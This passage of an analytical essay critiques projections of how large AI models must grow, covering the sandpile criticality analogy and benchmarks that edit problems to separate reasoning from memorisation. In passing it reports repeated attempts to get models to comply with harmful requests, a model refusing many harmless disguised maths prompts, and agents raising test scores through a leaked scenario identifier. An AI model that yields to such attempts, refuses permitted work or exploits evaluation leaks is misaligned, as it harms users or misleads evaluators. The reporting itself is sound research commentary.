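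Passing for human is also more than most jobs require. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) points out that passing for human is a sufficient condition for transformative AI, not a necessary one, as Epoch's paper acknowledges. The result is therefore an upper bound, and holds only if the scaling laws continue. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster would fail such a test because it doesn't move like a person. Similarly, a model can write correct, useful software in an unmistakably mechanical style.

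A more technical weakness is the assumption that the fitted E equals the unpredictability of human text. E may instead be the level at which one kind of network, trained in one way, stops improving. One answer is that a sufficiently large network can represent almost any pattern, so the two values should be close, but the measurements are too imprecise to confirm this. DeepMind's original fit put E at 1.69, and the reanalysis put it at 1.82. The difference of 0.13 is twice the reducible loss of the trillion-parameter model. With DeepMind's original constants, a model would need 10^17.7 parameters and 10^37.5 operations to last 100,000 tokens with the human judge. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) argues more generally that a credible floor requires measurements over a long range of resources.

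### The argument from small exponents

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, reached a conclusion more like the 10^26 paper's. They argue that scaling cannot make language models reliable enough for science with any reasonable amount of resources. They took OpenAI's scaling fits from 2020, treated the loss as an error and wrote it as (N/N_c)^(−α), where N_c is a constant and N can stand for parameters, data or computation. The fitted exponents were 0.075 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for computation. For most of the argument they used 0.1, which they considered generous.

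Cutting such an error tenfold requires increasing N by a factor of 10^(1/α). The table compares their exponents with the one for Monte Carlo simulation, a method that estimates a quantity from random samples and that scientists already consider slow. It also includes the size exponent from the Chinchilla reanalysis, which applies only to the reducible loss.

| Exponent | Scale needed to halve the error | Scale needed to cut it tenfold |
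|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Monte Carlo) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.35 (reducible loss, parameters) | 7 times | 720 times |
| 0.1 (rounded, for data or parameters) | 1,024 times | 10^10 times |
| 0.075 (parameters) | about 10,000 times | 2 × 10^13 times |
| 0.05 (computation) | about a million times | 10^20 times |

The factors of 10^10 for parameters and 10^20 for computation are compatible, because computation grows as the square of model size if data grows in proportion to it. For a model with a trillion parameters, a tenfold cut would require increasing the number of parameters to 10^22, or to 2 × 10^25 with the exponent of 0.075. The second number is close to Zhan and colleagues' figure, but this is a coincidence, because there is no particular reason to choose a tenfold cut for general tasks.

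The projection's arithmetic is right, but it relies on OpenAI's formula, which sets no lower limit on loss. The reanalysed Chinchilla formula includes a constant, E, for the loss that no amount of scaling can remove. E accounts for 1.82 of the trillion-parameter model's loss of 1.88, so the total can't be cut tenfold at any size. Cutting only the reducible part tenfold takes about 650 times as many parameters, with data growing in proportion, so neither calculation gives 10^10.

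Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) responded to this objection in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*. They call the floor a "pedestal" and write the loss as p + (1 − p)/N^α, where p is the floor as a share of the loss at N = 1. With α at 1/3, the pedestal makes up most of the loss once N exceeds ((1 − p)/p)³. This threshold is about a million when p is 0.01 and 64 when p is 0.2. Above it, total loss falls far more slowly than the exponent of 1/3 suggests. They conclude that the small exponents are the ones that matter for large models.

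This is true of total loss, but it isn't obvious why anyone would want total loss to fall. Someone forecasting a fair coin can never get below a loss of 0.69, even with nothing left to learn. Succi and colleagues compare language models with numerical methods for solving equations, whose error should vanish as resources grow. Such an equation has one solution to converge on, but a half-written web page has many reasonable continuations, and the pedestal partly reflects this variety.

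They also give a theoretical reason to expect small exponents. Earlier work by Sharma and Kaplan related the exponent to 4/d, where d is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the data. With d around 100, their figure for modern chatbots, this gives 0.04, and data that varies less smoothly would lower it further. However, they describe 4/d as a lower bound, so the true exponent could be larger. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* offers a competing theory in which the exponent for data could reach 0.5. If so, a tenfold cut in the reducible loss would take only 100 times as much data, the same as in Monte Carlo simulation.

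### Whether prediction error measures failure on tasks

Coveney and Succi themselves doubt that loss is a good measure of error. They call it a "pseudo-metric" because pushing it too low can make a model worse, and because a slightly wrong next word often does no harm, especially in reasoning that the model can revise. They expect the problem to disappear when models do quantitative science, where answers are right or wrong. Their expectation is reasonable for a model that must produce a number in one go, but much less so for one that can write and run a program to calculate it.

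Average loss weights every token equally, even though success on a task often depends on only a few of them. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, five of which decide whether it works, and the model gets each of those five right 90% of the time. It then succeeds 59% of the time. If training raises the 90% to 99% and changes nothing else, the model succeeds 95% of the time, so failures fall from 41% to 5%. The average loss falls by only about 0.0005 per token, or 0.03% of the trillion-parameter model's loss, so the loss curve looks flat.

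Loss can also improve without improving performance on tasks. A model that gets better at guessing strangers' names or the opening words of paragraphs will have a lower loss, but it won't write better programs. Coveney and Succi cite GPT-4.5 as an example of diminishing returns because it relied on sheer scale and gained little in mathematics and science. But as Kaplan's figures showed, it predicted text better than o3, a more capable reasoning model. GPT-4.5 is at least as good an example of how a model can be better at predicting text without being better at solving problems.

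Retrying can completely change the relation. If each attempt independently fails 10% of the time and a check catches every failure, all three of three attempts fail only 0.1% of the time. This cuts failures a hundredfold for at most three times the computation. Coveney and Succi recommend a similar approach, in which language models propose steps and other components evaluate them.

Within one family of models trained in the same way, lower loss usually goes with better results, so loss is a useful guide for developers. But it is a poor basis for calculating the scale needed to reach a given failure rate, because the relationship between loss and failure rate depends on the task, the training after the initial stage, and whether the system can check its work.

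### Why the estimates differ so much

The last column of this table converts training operations to parameters with the 20-token rule, except where the estimate was already in parameters.

| Projection | Target | Result | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Decay rate of 3 on English web pages | 10^26 parameters | 10^26 |
| Cotra, median | Human-level AI | 10^35 operations | 3 × 10^16 |
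| Cotra, lowest to highest anchor | The same | 10^24 to 10^41 operations | 10^11 to 3 × 10^19 |
| Direct approach, illustrative inputs | 100,000 tokens that pass as human | 10^34 operations | 10^16 |
| Coveney and Succi | A tenth of the current loss | 10^10 times the size, 10^20 times the computation | 10^22, starting from 10^12 |

Cotra's estimate depends mainly on assumptions about the brain and the horizon length. The other three projections extend a power law in model size, so their results depend largely on the exponent. Doubling or halving the measured quantity requires 7 times as many parameters at an exponent of 0.35, about 1,000 times as many at 0.1, and 5 × 10^16 times as many at 0.018, the illustrative slope for the decay rate.

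These exponents differ mostly because each group measured a different quantity, and a single set of trained models could produce all three. Reducible loss falls quickly because it leaves out the unpredictability of the text. Total loss includes that unpredictability and falls slowly. The decay rate also includes it and barely changes with model size.

*Coupled Scaling* describes an apparent wall as specific to a task, a resource and a range of budgets. The 10^26 figure should be qualified in the same way. It applies to predicting the hardest-to-guess words on English web pages by increasing model size alone, and it extrapolates a line fitted to models of at most 72 billion parameters. The direct approach measures something closer to usable writing, and its size estimate for a book-length text is ten billion times smaller.

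## Testing whether human tasks are critical

The projection reaches 10^26 parameters because the decay rate rises slowly with model size. Zhan and colleagues explain the slow rise by arguing that human tasks are "critical", meaning that a slight change in a question can require an entirely different answer. A system that imitates remembered answers would then go badly wrong on new questions, however many answers it remembered. The explanation matters because a fitted line is easier to trust far beyond its data if a known mechanism produces it.

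### A sandpile worked by hand

The idea comes from physics. Power laws turn up in many natural signals and shapes, from the flow of the Nile to coastlines. Physicists already knew that power laws appear at critical points, such as the exact temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, but this didn't explain why they appear in nature, where nobody tunes the conditions so precisely. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), in *Self-Organized Criticality*, proposed that some systems reach a critical state by themselves. If someone drops sand slowly onto a table, the pile steepens until it is barely stable. From then on, each new grain may do nothing or start an avalanche of any size, up to the whole pile.

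Their sandpile model is a grid of numbers, each giving the height of the sand on one square. In the version that Dhar, in *Studying Self-Organized Criticality with Exactly Solved Models*, uses for teaching, a new grain lands on a random square. Any square higher than 4 topples, which means that it loses four grains and each of its four neighbours gains one. Grains that go over the edge disappear. The toppling continues until no square is higher than 4, and the size of the avalanche is the number of topplings. In Dhar's example, the new grain lands in the second row, third column:

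| Before the grain | After the first toppling | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 2 4 3 | 4 2 5 3 | 4 3 2 1 |
| 2 3 4 4 | 2 4 1 5 | 2 4 3 2 |
| 4 1 2 2 | 4 1 3 2 | 4 1 3 3 |
| 3 1 3 4 | 3 1 3 4 | 3 1 3 4 |

The grain raises its square to 5, so the square topples and raises the squares above it and to its right to 5. Those two squares topple together and raise the top right corner from 3 to 5, so the corner topples too. The avalanche has a size of 4, and four grains have left the grid.

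If the grain had landed elsewhere on this grid, it would usually have toppled nothing. Of the 16 squares, ten produce no toppling, three produce one and three produce four. Large piles are similar. In an unlimited two-dimensional pile, 44.6% of squares are at the maximum height of 4 (Poghosyan, Priezzhev and Ruelle, 2011, *Return probability for the loop-erased random walk and mean height in sandpile*), so about 55% of new grains topple nothing.

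### From sand to answers

Zhan and colleagues model a question and its answer as a network of concepts, in which linked concepts depend on each other. Changing the question slightly disturbs one concept, like adding a grain to a sandpile. The change may spread from concept to concept in an avalanche until the answer is correct again, and the avalanche's size represents how far the correct answer has moved. If a system recalls its answer to a similar question and searches outward from there, it will fail more times when the correct answer has moved farther. Avalanche sizes follow a power law, so failure counts should follow one too, and the group found that they roughly do.

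The group concludes that current systems rely on memory and exploration. A system that understood the mechanism would not need to search, just as someone who knows the toppling rule can work out the final pile without guessing.

This last point is right, but it weakens the link to model size. Turning over any coin in a row changes whether the number of heads is even or odd, yet a child can find the answer by counting. So a task can be as sensitive as possible to small changes and still have a simple rule. Criticality would explain why imitation takes so many resources, but we can't use it to estimate how many are needed to learn the rule.

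The evidence linking sandpiles to human tasks is also thin. The group simulated sandpiles on ordinary grids and noted that the curves resembled its measured failure counts. The simulation used no data about concepts or answers, so it could only confirm that sandpiles produce power laws. The failure counts behind the 10^26 figure came from predicting the next word of web pages, where nobody had changed a question.

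Dhar reports that careful experiments with real sand do not find the power law. The slope builds up by a couple of degrees and then collapses in one big avalanche, at nearly regular intervals. Piles of long-grain rice, however, do behave critically. If the shape of the grains can determine whether the model fits a real pile, someone needs to measure whether the model fits mathematics or law.

Two steps in the argument also have mathematical problems. The first assumes that the number of failures is proportional to the distance the answer has moved. Suppose an answer consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, and a system tries the remembered answer first, then every answer that differs from it in one choice, then in two, and so on. The system fails at least 101 times if the correct answer differs in two choices, and at least 166,751 times if it differs in four. The number of candidates grows far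 faster than the distance, so a power law in distances would give failure counts a much heavier tail, with a decay rate close to 1.

The second problem is that the number of topplings doesn't measure how much the pile has changed. If every square in a 100 by 100 block topples once, each square inside the block loses four grains and gets four back from its neighbours, so its height doesn't change. The avalanche size is 10,000, but only about 800 squares along the edge of the block change height. If the final pile stands for the new answer, avalanche size greatly exaggerates how different that answer is.

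### The examples from expert work

The group's physics example is that a material's state, or whether it is a superconductor, depends on which side of a threshold its temperature lies. Water at normal pressure shows that such thresholds cause an imitator few errors. Only two of the 200 one-degree steps between −50 °C and 150 °C change the answer, at the freezing and boiling points. Someone who had memorised the state of water at every tenth degree, and copied the nearest entry, would be wrong over at most five degrees around each threshold, or 5% of the range in total. Even there, because only three answers are possible, they would fail at most twice before finding the right one.

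This is also the wrong kind of criticality. Bak and colleagues describe theirs as "fundamentally different" from a phase transition, which someone can reach only by tuning a quantity such as temperature. A sandpile reaches its critical state through a long history of added grains, whereas the answer to a question about water doesn't depend on what anyone asked before.

The group's example from mathematics is Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that x^n + y^n = z^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Changing n from 2 to 3 changes the answer from infinitely many solutions to none, but increasing n further has no effect on the answer.

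The group is thinking more of the proofs than the answers, since mathematicians settled some small values of n early but needed centuries to prove the general case. But even proofs carry over well. A sixth power is also a cube, so a proof for n = 3 covers 6, 9, 12 and every other multiple of 3. A proof for n = 4 covers the multiples of 4, so the two proofs together settle half of all values of n. Other values, such as 5 and 7, needed new arguments. So a small edit to the problem can make a remembered proof useless, but very often the proof still works.

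The legal example is stronger. A single fact about what a defendant intended can separate murder from manslaughter, or justified self-defence from a crime. Many other facts in a case file, such as the colour of a car, could usually change without affecting the charge. In medicine, the group cites small genetic differences between cancer patients that lead to very different responses to immunotherapy, which fits the theory well. Its other medical example does not fit. The group says that small changes in a diabetic's blood sugar call for "precise adjustments in treatment", but a precise adjustment is a small change in the answer.

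Most of these examples involve thresholds, which produce a jump at a particular place, whereas a critical sandpile produces avalanches of every size. The sandpile is also much less sensitive to small changes than human tasks are in the group's description, where "a small change results in entirely different answers". Even when a grain starts an avalanche, the avalanche is usually small. If avalanche sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5 from one toppling upwards, 38% stop after a single toppling and only 8% reach 100 topplings.

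If human tasks were like sandpiles, most slight edits would leave the correct answer the same or nearly the same. Imitation would usually work, and its rare failures would sometimes be enormous. This describes the measured models, which often get the answer right at once, better than the group's own wording does.

### Other ways to get a power law

Many processes unrelated to criticality also produce power laws. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a mixture of easy and hard problems can produce one in repeated attempts at mathematics. They found the same pattern when people tried repeatedly to get leading AI systems to comply with 159 harmful requests. A small Llama 3 model was an exception. Its success rates lacked the tail of nearly impossible requests, and its results did not follow the power law.

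This is hard to explain by the nature of the tasks, because all the models faced the same requests. The small Llama model probably showed no power law because few of the requests were very hard for it. The group's account might suggest instead that it had grasped a mechanism that stronger models had missed, but that is much less likely.

Strangers' names on web pages can also produce a power law, and many other curves look almost like a power law over the short range the group fitted.

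The most interesting alternative keeps the group's picture of a system searching outward from remembered answers but drops criticality. Suppose each additional concept that has to change in the correct answer makes an edit five times less common and gives the system ten times as many candidates to try. Then runs of failure ten times as long are one-fifth as common, which is a power law with a decay rate of 1 + log₁₀ 5, or about 1.7.

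In this account, the distribution of the number of concepts that change falls exponentially, and the power law comes entirely from the search. This also offers a simple explanation for why better models score higher. If a model narrows the candidates per concept from ten to three, the decay rate rises to about 2.5. If it narrows them to two, the rate is 3.3, which is at the Autonomous Level. These numbers are invented, but they show that we can't use failure counts to distinguish a critical task from an ordinary one. That would require measuring how far the correct answers move.

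### Larger models as higher-dimensional sandpiles

To explain why larger models do better, the group compares them with sandpiles in more dimensions. Each site has four neighbours on a flat grid, six in three dimensions and eight in four. The group argues that the extra connections let a disturbed pile settle sooner, which raises the exponent of its avalanche sizes. In the same way, a larger model would have more paths from remembered answers to new ones.

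Bak and colleagues measured an exponent of about 1 in two dimensions and 1.35 in three, using small grids. Lübeck and Usadel (1997), in *The Bak-Tang-Wiesenfeld sandpile model around the upper critical dimension*, simulated larger ones in up to six dimensions. The exponent rises at first and then stops:

| Dimensions | Exponent of avalanche sizes | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | Simulation |
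| 3 | 1.33 | Simulation |
| 4 | 1.5 | Theory and simulation, though some simulations disagree |
| 5 or more | 1.5 | Proof |

This is because a grid with many dimensions has so much room that the branches of an avalanche rarely meet. Each toppling then sets off one more on average. If it set off fewer, avalanches would die out before carrying enough sand to the edge, and if it set off more, they would grow without limit. Adding neighbours doesn't change this average, because each neighbour is then less likely to be about to topple. For such a process, the chance of at least n topplings falls as n^(−1/2), so the chance of exactly n falls as n^(−3/2).

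Hutchcroft (2018), in *Universality of high-dimensional spanning forests and sandpiles*, proved that this holds on grids of five or more dimensions and on many other regular networks. The four-dimensional case is disputed. The review *Sandpile models* (2014) states the conjecture that the exponents stop changing at four dimensions. *Mean-field behavior of the sandpile model below the upper critical dimension* reports four-dimensional simulations whose exponents differ significantly from the expected values, which suggests that the exponents stop changing only at five dimensions or above.

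Lübeck (1998), in *Logarithmic corrections of the avalanche distributions of sandpile models*, traced the disagreement to small grids and to slowly varying corrections that appear only in four dimensions. He used at least 50 million avalanches per measurement because his earlier 2 million had left too much uncertainty. The dispute doesn't affect the analogy, since both sides can accept a value of 1.5 in five or more dimensions.

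The group's own simulations covered two, three and four dimensions. They therefore captured the whole rise in the exponent and stopped where it ends.

A short argument by Dhar shows, without any simulation, that the exponent of a sandpile can't be above 2 in any number of dimensions. Every added grain must eventually leave, and it can leave only at the edge. On a grid of side L, it needs at least about L topplings on average to get there, so the average avalanche grows without limit as the grid grows. A power law with an exponent above 2 would have a finite average. If failure counts were proportional to avalanche sizes, every such system would stay at the Limited Level forever.

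The analogy therefore contradicts the projection it is supposed to explain. On the group's straight line, the decay rate passes 2 and reaches 3 at 10^26 parameters. On a sandpile grid, it levels off at 1.5, so no model would ever be large enough to reach 3. The group's measurements also disagree with the analogy. Some of its image-search models had decay rates of around 1.7, and its better classifiers of handwritten digits had rates above 2.

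The concepts in the group's drawing form an irregular network, so a defender could reply that a grid is the wrong comparison. *Sandpile Models on complex networks* (2026) proves that on scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have very many links, the exponent does change if some sand disappears during toppling. It also finds that some tree-like networks do not follow the ideal power law. Dhar's limit depends on sand leaving only at the edge, so it would not apply if sand could vanish anywhere. A suitable network might therefore allow a higher exponent, but someone would have to explain which network describes human concepts and why it changes as a model grows. Without that explanation, the analogy can fit almost any exponent, so it can't be used to predict one.

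More basically, the argument is inconsistent about what the network represents. In the first part, the network represents the task, and an avalanche is the distance the correct answer moves when a fact changes, which doesn't depend on who is answering. In the part about scaling, the network represents the model's own paths between ideas, which do change with size. A larger model may well search better, but its size doesn't affect how far a correct legal or medical answer moves.

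### The best case for the idea

The idea that human tasks are critical is most convincing for expert work, where thresholds and exceptions are common. A claim can fail because it was filed a day late. A drug that is safe for most patients can be dangerous when taken with another. One wrong character can stop a program from running.

Experts probably also see these cases more often than they would in a random sample. People tend to settle disputes with an obvious outcome and go to court over those with an uncertain one. An edit that would rarely matter in a random story about two neighbours might often matter in a case that reached a judge. An imitator that handled every routine case could still score badly in the Survival Game because of the exceptions.

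Imitation is even harder when the answer depends on combinations of facts. With 20 yes-or-no facts that can interact in any way, there are about a million possible cases (2^20), and a few thousand remembered examples cover very few of them. With 40 facts, there are about a trillion cases. This is a better reason than the sandpile to want systems that use rules, and it doesn't depend on avalanches or power laws. It also suggests that imitation is good enough for tasks where only a few facts matter at a time.

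### Measuring how far correct answers move

A direct test would take questions with definite correct answers and change one number, word or fact at a time. The researchers should choose the edits at random from a list made in advance, because an expert asked for interesting edits would mostly look for thresholds. Software or independent experts would then work out the new correct answer, and the researchers would record how much of it had changed, including every case where nothing did.

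Spreadsheets and programs are good places to begin. Cells in a spreadsheet depend on other cells, much like the concepts in the group's network. Someone can change one input and count how many other cells change. The software recalculates the values without any AI system or human judgement, so the result depends only on the task. For a legal or medical question, the researchers could count how many steps in an expert's reasoning had to change, although experts might disagree about what counts as a step.

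Counting how many edits change the answer would test the claim that slight changes usually demand new answers, and a few hundred edits per task would be enough. Measuring the larger changes would test whether the task behaves like a sandpile, with change sizes that follow a power law. Suppose 1,000 edits each changed the answer. Under a power law with an exponent of 1.5, and with a large enough task, about 77 would change at least 100 items and about eight would change at least 10,000. If the sizes instead fell off exponentially with an average of 10 items, probably none would change even 100.

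Testing tasks of different sizes would make the result much more convincing. In a critical sandpile, the largest avalanches grow with the pile, and Lübeck and Usadel relied on this to measure their exponents. Researchers could compare spreadsheets with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cells. If the task is critical, the largest changes should grow steadily with the size of the spreadsheet. If the largest changes level off at, say, 30 cells even as the spreadsheets get bigger, the task has thresholds but isn't critical.

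The same edited questions could test the claim about AI. Researchers would count a model's failures on each question and compare them with how far the edit moved the correct answer. Failures should rise with that distance if the model searches outward from remembered answers, but not if it uses the rule. The comparison would have to allow for difficulty, because an edit that changes many steps may also make the problem longer, and long problems cause errors even in a system that knows the rule. A fair control would be an unrelated problem of the same length for which the model remembers no similar answer.

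## Telling a grasp of mechanisms from imitation

Zhan and colleagues conclude that current AI systems handle new problems by "memorization and exploration", searching outward from remembered answers. They inferred this from the shape of the failure curve, which roughly follows a power law, as avalanche sizes in a sandpile do. They didn't examine how any model reached an answer.

The curve can't support this conclusion, because a system that uses the right rule can produce the same curve. Suppose a system knows the correct method for every problem in a set but makes errors on a fixed share s of its steps, and any error makes the answer wrong. It then solves a problem of n steps with probability (1 − s)^n. Suppose also that each additional step makes a problem 10% rarer. Over repeated attempts, its failure counts then roughly follow a power law with a decay rate of 1 + ln(0.9)/ln(1 − s). If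 the system makes errors on 20% of steps, the rate is about 1.5, at the Limited Level. If it uses the same rule but makes errors on only 5% of steps, the rate is just over 3, at the Autonomous Level.

### Degrees of grasp

Someone grasps a mechanism when they use the rule that generates the right answers. They keep succeeding when names, numbers and wording change, whereas an imitator succeeds only when the question resembles one they remember. In practice, the two mix. A child who adds 358 and 467 on paper recalls memorised single-digit sums and combines them with a rule for carrying. The same child may grasp addition but only imitate with fractions, so a judgment about whether a system grasps mechanisms means little unless it specifies the task.

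*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses a definition that allows for this. It considers only pairings of a model with a problem that the model always solves. Researchers make changes to the problem such as rephrasing it, renaming its objects, adding distractions or typos, and inserting a contradiction that leaves it with no solution. They label the pairing "robust" if accuracy never drops by more than 10 percentage points, and "spurious" if it drops by 25 or more on any kind of change. Cases in between get no label.

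Using the worst result makes the test strict but also sensitive to chance. If there are seven kinds of rewrite and each accuracy comes from eight tries, a model that is right 95% of the time on every version of a problem would still be labeled "spurious" about a third of the time by chance alone.

### Edits that keep the method

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) is the best-known test with edited problems. It turned 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models it tested scored consistently lower on the variants, and the paper concluded that they lacked genuine reasoning. It also tested harder versions and versions with irrelevant clauses added. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports drops of more than 60% from simple changes such as an inserted clause.

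In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models on the variants with new names and numbers. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. One answer to each of 100 original questions is a small sample. For a model that scores 80%, chance typically shifts the result by about four points, and a shift of eight would not be surprising. The lack of a significant drop in the other 12 doesn't prove that those models are robust, but it undermines a general claim about language models.

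They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although the original study had reported no significant increase in range. After they accounted for this, four of the eight models no longer showed a significant drop. When the models wrote short programs for a computer to run, large numbers no longer made a significant difference. One of the eight, Microsoft's small phi-2, seems to have set problems up correctly but made arithmetic mistakes. Only two of the models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns. All 20 models were old and had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence either way about current systems.

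Even a perfect version of this test would not address criticality, because the old method still produces the right answer when the numbers change. Zhan and colleagues are concerned with slight changes that require a response the old method would not produce.

### Edits that break the method

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, addressed that concern more directly. They took 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH set and had 12 doctoral students edit each one twice, changing as little of the text as possible. The original method still worked after the simple edit but not after the hard one. Both edits changed the answer, so a memorised answer to the original problem was always wrong. They tested 18 models without letting them run code, and the table gives the percentage correct for six.

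| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

MetaMath-13B is the clearest case of imitation. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's published training set but only 5% of those from the test set. The two strongest models scored almost as well on the simple edits as on the original problems, but roughly 15 points lower on the hard edits.

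One of the problems shows how a hard edit can make a model fail. Ten people sit at a round table, and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The chance that the three were sitting next to each other is 1/12. In the edited version, the three present in a specific order, and the first and second must be neighbours, as must the second and third. The second presenter therefore has to sit in the middle, and the chance falls to 1/36. In one response, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. Over 20 attempts it was right half the time, and only 30% of its errors were of this kind.

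The hard edits also made the problems more difficult, so imitation explains only part of the drop. The annotators raised the degrees of polynomials and made numbers too large for brute force. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand for each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to misapplied memories. With only 20 cases, the true share for o1-mini could be from about 20% to 60%.

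In a further experiment, the researchers kept the difficulty fixed but showed each model the original problem and its solution before asking the edited one. This helped with many hard edits, but it also led models to fail on many that they had solved unaided. For the large models, these new failures equalled 18–40% of the number of problems they had originally got wrong. Some answers would change on any second run, so the example can't account for all of these failures. But the new failures nearly cancelled the gains, and most models improved by less than 5 points.

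*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) introduced *RoR-Bench*, which avoids the problem of difficulty in another way, by changing one condition in elementary-school questions. It found that models' accuracy often fell by more than 60%. In an example from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), a model given an altered Fibonacci rabbit puzzle treated "permanently infertile" rabbits as temporarily infertile, which turned the puzzle back into the familiar one. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found that the best of its 11 models were almost perfect on well-known puzzles but much worse on altered ones, and that better prompts narrowed the gap but did not close it.

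A person might make some of these mistakes too. Someone who reads a famous riddle with one odd word may assume the word is a misprint, which is often the right guess in ordinary use.

None of these tests can settle whether human tasks are critical, because their writers deliberately chose edits that matter. The tests show how a model responds to such edits, but not how often they occur in real work.

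### How newer models cope

Unedited problems no longer separate the best models. Vals AI stopped adding models to *MATH 500*, its ranking on a selection of MATH problems, because scores had saturated, with Gemini 3 Pro at 96.4% in January 2026.

Results on edited problems vary with the model and the edit. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised competition problems without changing the mathematics. They reversed words, wrote the text around the edge of a rectangle, or interleaved two problems, and always told the model how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly coped, while openly available models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 also did badly, but largely because it refused many of the disguised prompts, which a count of right answers can't distinguish from failures of reasoning.

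The same disguises make it hard to say what the open models lacked, because a model may fail to read a disguised problem that it could otherwise solve. To separate these two abilities, Golikov and colleagues gave the models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open models still lost accuracy, which suggests that they have trouble with long stretches of their own working.

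A test on computer programs comes closer to the thresholds Zhan and colleagues describe. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) used CRUXEval, in which a model has to state what a short program outputs. GPT-5.2 scored 99.1% on the original inputs and 19.5 points lower on altered ones, which suggests it had memorized some of the originals. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the most robust models, did slightly better on the altered inputs than on the originals. But when an altered input made the program crash, it predicted any error only 51% of the time. A crash is the sort of complete change of answer that Zhan and colleagues describe. Some of the misses may be due to a prompt that leads a model to expect an ordinary output.

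A system cannot solve an unsolved problem by remembering the answer, because nobody has found one. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) tested nine systems on mathematical problems with automatic checks on the solutions. Three of them, all based on OpenAI models, produced solutions to unsolved problems, and those solutions passed the checks. A system could still solve such a problem by applying a familiar technique where nobody had tried it, but human mathematicians often do the same.

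### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict its data almost perfectly without learning the law that produced them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) trained a 109-million-parameter network on simulated planetary orbits. The network predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law, under which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They trained the network a little further to output forces and searched for the formula that best fitted them. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and not on distance at all. The search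 found the correct law for a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

The team found something similar with the board game Othello. A network that had learned to predict legal moves often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had learned enough of the position for its training task. This shortcut had a practical drawback, because networks that tracked the true state better also did better on new tasks about the board.

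Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the orbit result to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network began with no information about which positions were close together. Without a good map of space, a network can't calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

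Liu and colleagues gave the network continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions it could use. With two, it encoded the forces almost exactly (R² of about 0.999), but with 100 it encoded the shape of the ellipse, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. The ellipse-fitting version made better predictions because errors in any one position matter less when it uses many.

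Fitting an ellipse is more than imitation, since it applies a general rule to orbits the network has never seen. But the rule would fail if a rocket engine or a passing star pushed the planet off its path, whereas a force law could account for the push. The original simulations left out the planets' pull on each other, so learning forces instead of ellipses would hardly have improved a network's predictions on the training data.

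This suggests that what a network learns depends on the cases it sees. If slight changes to human tasks often change the right answer, data about those tasks should contain many examples on which a shortcut fails, and training should steer models away from it. Criticality would then make imitation less useful and the rule easier to learn. Both orbit studies used small, specialised networks, so we can't tell from them how far this has happened in a large language model.

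### Drones that survive for the wrong reason

In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models act as drone designers. Each model divided protection among seven parts, such as the engine, the wings and the antenna. It could send out 200 drones in up to ten batches, and it saw damage reports only from those that returned. It then submitted a final design and a report explaining it, and the researchers tested the design on 1,000 drones.

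Each of the 14 scenarios had a hidden cause that made the obvious conclusion wrong. In one, a working antenna emitted signals that helped the enemy find the drone, so most surviving drones had broken antennas. An agent that saw only this pattern might strengthen the antennas and lose more drones.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.5, reached a 68% survival rate, while the best possible rate was 78–85%, depending on the scenario. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning, and causal reasoning scores stayed near zero even when a design beat the winning threshold. Agents had mostly found good designs by trial and error. Larger reasoning budgets did not consistently help. Causal reasoning was the only part of the report's score that predicted how well success in the trials would carry over to the final fleet.

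The survival gap overstates the agents' weakness. If an agent splits its 200 drones evenly over ten batches, each batch has 20 drones. At a true survival rate of 70%, chance moves a batch's result by about 10 percentage points either way, so even an expert would struggle to distinguish a design that saves 68% from one that saves 78%. The researchers calculated the best possible rates from equations that no agent could see. The reports are better evidence, but still indirect, since an agent can exploit a cause without explaining it well.

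Some agents also survived more often because they found the hidden scenario through an identifier that the software had leaked. This raised survival in the affected trials by 18.5 points on average until the researchers fixed the leak, but the increase did not show that the agents understood drones.

### Inside the network

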